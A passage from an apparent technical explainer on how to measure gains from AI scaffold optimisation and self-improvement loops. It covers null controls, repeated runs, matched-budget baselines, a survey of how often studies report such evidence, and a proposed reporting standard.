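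For an engineer who will deploy one scaffold, a plain audit measures that scaffold's performance more directly than SIREN does. SIREN also keeps the finished search fixed, so it can't show how much the result would vary if the optimiser ran again. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. SIREN would also be expensive to use on agents, since scoring six scaffolds on 1,100 tasks would cost about $14,000 at Balatro's price per game.

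### Null controls

The formula for useless candidates assumes independent errors. A null control measures the false gain with the loop's actual tasks, agent and acceptance rule.

Chen and colleagues mention two designs, inert proposals and shuffled feedback, which measure different things. If every proposal is inert, the whole reported gain is luck. Shuffled feedback attaches scores and traces to the wrong candidates, but the proposer can still write a useful edit from general knowledge. If the final scaffold from that loop does well in an audit, its gain measures how much the proposer can achieve without learning from the results.

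A single null search gives a noisy estimate of the false gain. With 20 useless candidates and three Balatro games each, the false gain averages about 5.5 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 3 rounds between searches. Running nine null searches would estimate the average to within about one round and cost $1,150.

#### A measured null for trained weights

*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows how misleading a single null measurement can be, though it studies trained weights rather than scaffolds. Xu, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to maths problems and ran an untrained copy through the same evaluation. Anything the untrained copy seemed to learn was measurement error.

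With one answer per problem, the untrained copy appeared to learn 6 of 200 problems and forget 9. With success rates estimated from 128 answers per problem, it appeared to learn none and forget one. Much of the change came from the server processing requests together. Sending them one at a time reduced the changed results from 16 to 4.

Xu and colleagues also examined a measure of new ability, the number of problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. The untrained copy "gained" 7 of 25 such problems. It answered each of the seven correctly only once, so requiring two correct answers seemed to remove the error completely.

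The study's eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model allowed 110 before-and-after comparisons. With two correct answers required, the average false rate was 5.8%, higher than the 4.8% recorded for one of the trained models. Estimates based on four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and every estimate came within 2 percentage points of the result from all eleven only when nine evaluations were used.

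These repeated measurements needed no extra experiments, because every training run began by evaluating the same untrained model. Scaffold searches usually begin by scoring the starting scaffold, so a team that runs several searches can collect repeats the same way. *AgentSWE* did so, though its four or five scores per benchmark may be too few. But the untrained model never went through a search, so this control measures only evaluation noise. Measuring the winner's curse requires a null search that also selects a winner.

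### Rerunning the whole loop

Measuring optimiser noise requires repeated searches. Each search starts from the original scaffold, with no record of earlier searches, and an engineer audits the final version. Using new development tasks for each search also shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks.

Chen and colleagues ask researchers to say whether they are estimating the average gain or the chance of any gain. The table shows that a few searches can establish little about either. It assumes that audited gains have a standard deviation of 5 points across searches, and the last column gives a 95% lower bound.

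| Searches | 95% interval for the average gain | Chance of a gain, if every search succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±45 points | at least 22% |
| 3 | ±12 points | at least 37% |
| 5 | ±6 points | at least 55% |
| 10 | ±4 points | at least 74% |

On the 48 WebArena tasks that span several websites, Ye and colleagues found that the best of three ReasoningBank runs beat the worst by 10.4 points, or five tasks. Without memory, the gap was 2.1 points, or one task. In the weight-training study, one self-training method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs.

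Reruns show only the effects of factors that vary between them. Three ReasoningBank runs with WebArena's tasks in their default order gave a small average gain, and a loss appeared only when the tasks were shuffled.

### A baseline with the same budget

A repeatable gain may still come from a larger budget. Chen and colleagues distinguish the cost of running the agent from the cost of the search. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 comparison tests the agent by giving both scaffolds the same number of attempts per task. An optimiser can be tested by comparing it with another way of using the same search budget.

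For Balatro, one such baseline would have the proposer write 20 edits to the starting scaffold without seeing scores or traces. The engineer would choose among them with the same three games each and audit the winner. If the winner did as well as the optimiser's final version, the traces and the repeated rounds of editing would have added nothing.

Two searches can test the same number of candidates and still use different amounts of resources. A proposer that reads dozens of files before each edit uses far more tokens than one that reads none, so researchers comparing the two should state whether they matched rollouts, tokens or dollars.

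### How often studies report this evidence

Chen and colleagues read 114 studies of systems that improve themselves or other AI systems. Ninety of the studies describe their own loops as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that gets better at making further improvements. The studies cover weight training and other methods as well as scaffold editing. The table gives the share of the 90 that reported each kind of evidence.

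| Evidence | Share of 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 60% |
| Baseline with a matched budget | 37% |
| Audits of two or more runs of the loop | 22% |
| Null control | 19% |

Another 73% ran the loop once or didn't say how many times. In 11 studies, the researchers reported the version that scored best on the evaluation benchmark, which makes that benchmark part of the selection.

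The true shares may be lower. A language-model assistant helped with the first round of coding, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. Their codes differed 177 times, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of those cases. In this sample, 45% of the studies that claimed recursive self-improvement tested on unused tasks, and 14% audited two or more runs. Only 22 studies in the sample made that claim, so the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 27% to 65% and 5% to 33%.

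Nobody individually checked the codes for most studies outside this sample, although a person did check how some of those studies compared earlier and later versions of the improvement procedure. The search covered only preprints that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, so the shares may not apply to scaffold optimisation in general. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 established works, mostly from outside that search, and 25% of those works audited repeated runs. The coding records only what a paper reports, and some researchers may have run checks they didn't report.

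### What a report of a gain should contain

Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard in which the evidence depends on the claim. For an optimised scaffold, a useful report would give:

- the starting and final versions' scores on unused tasks, with the number of rollouts and a confidence interval for the gain
- the development score, the number of candidates tried and the rule that chose the final version
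- the grader used in the audit, whether it also guided the search, and how often it agrees with an independent check
- the audited gain from every run of the loop, including failures, or a statement that the claim covers only one scaffold
- the gain from null searches, if the optimiser tried many candidates
- the result of spending the same budget another way, if the report credits the optimiser with the gain
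- the total cost, including the proposer, discarded candidates and any human repairs
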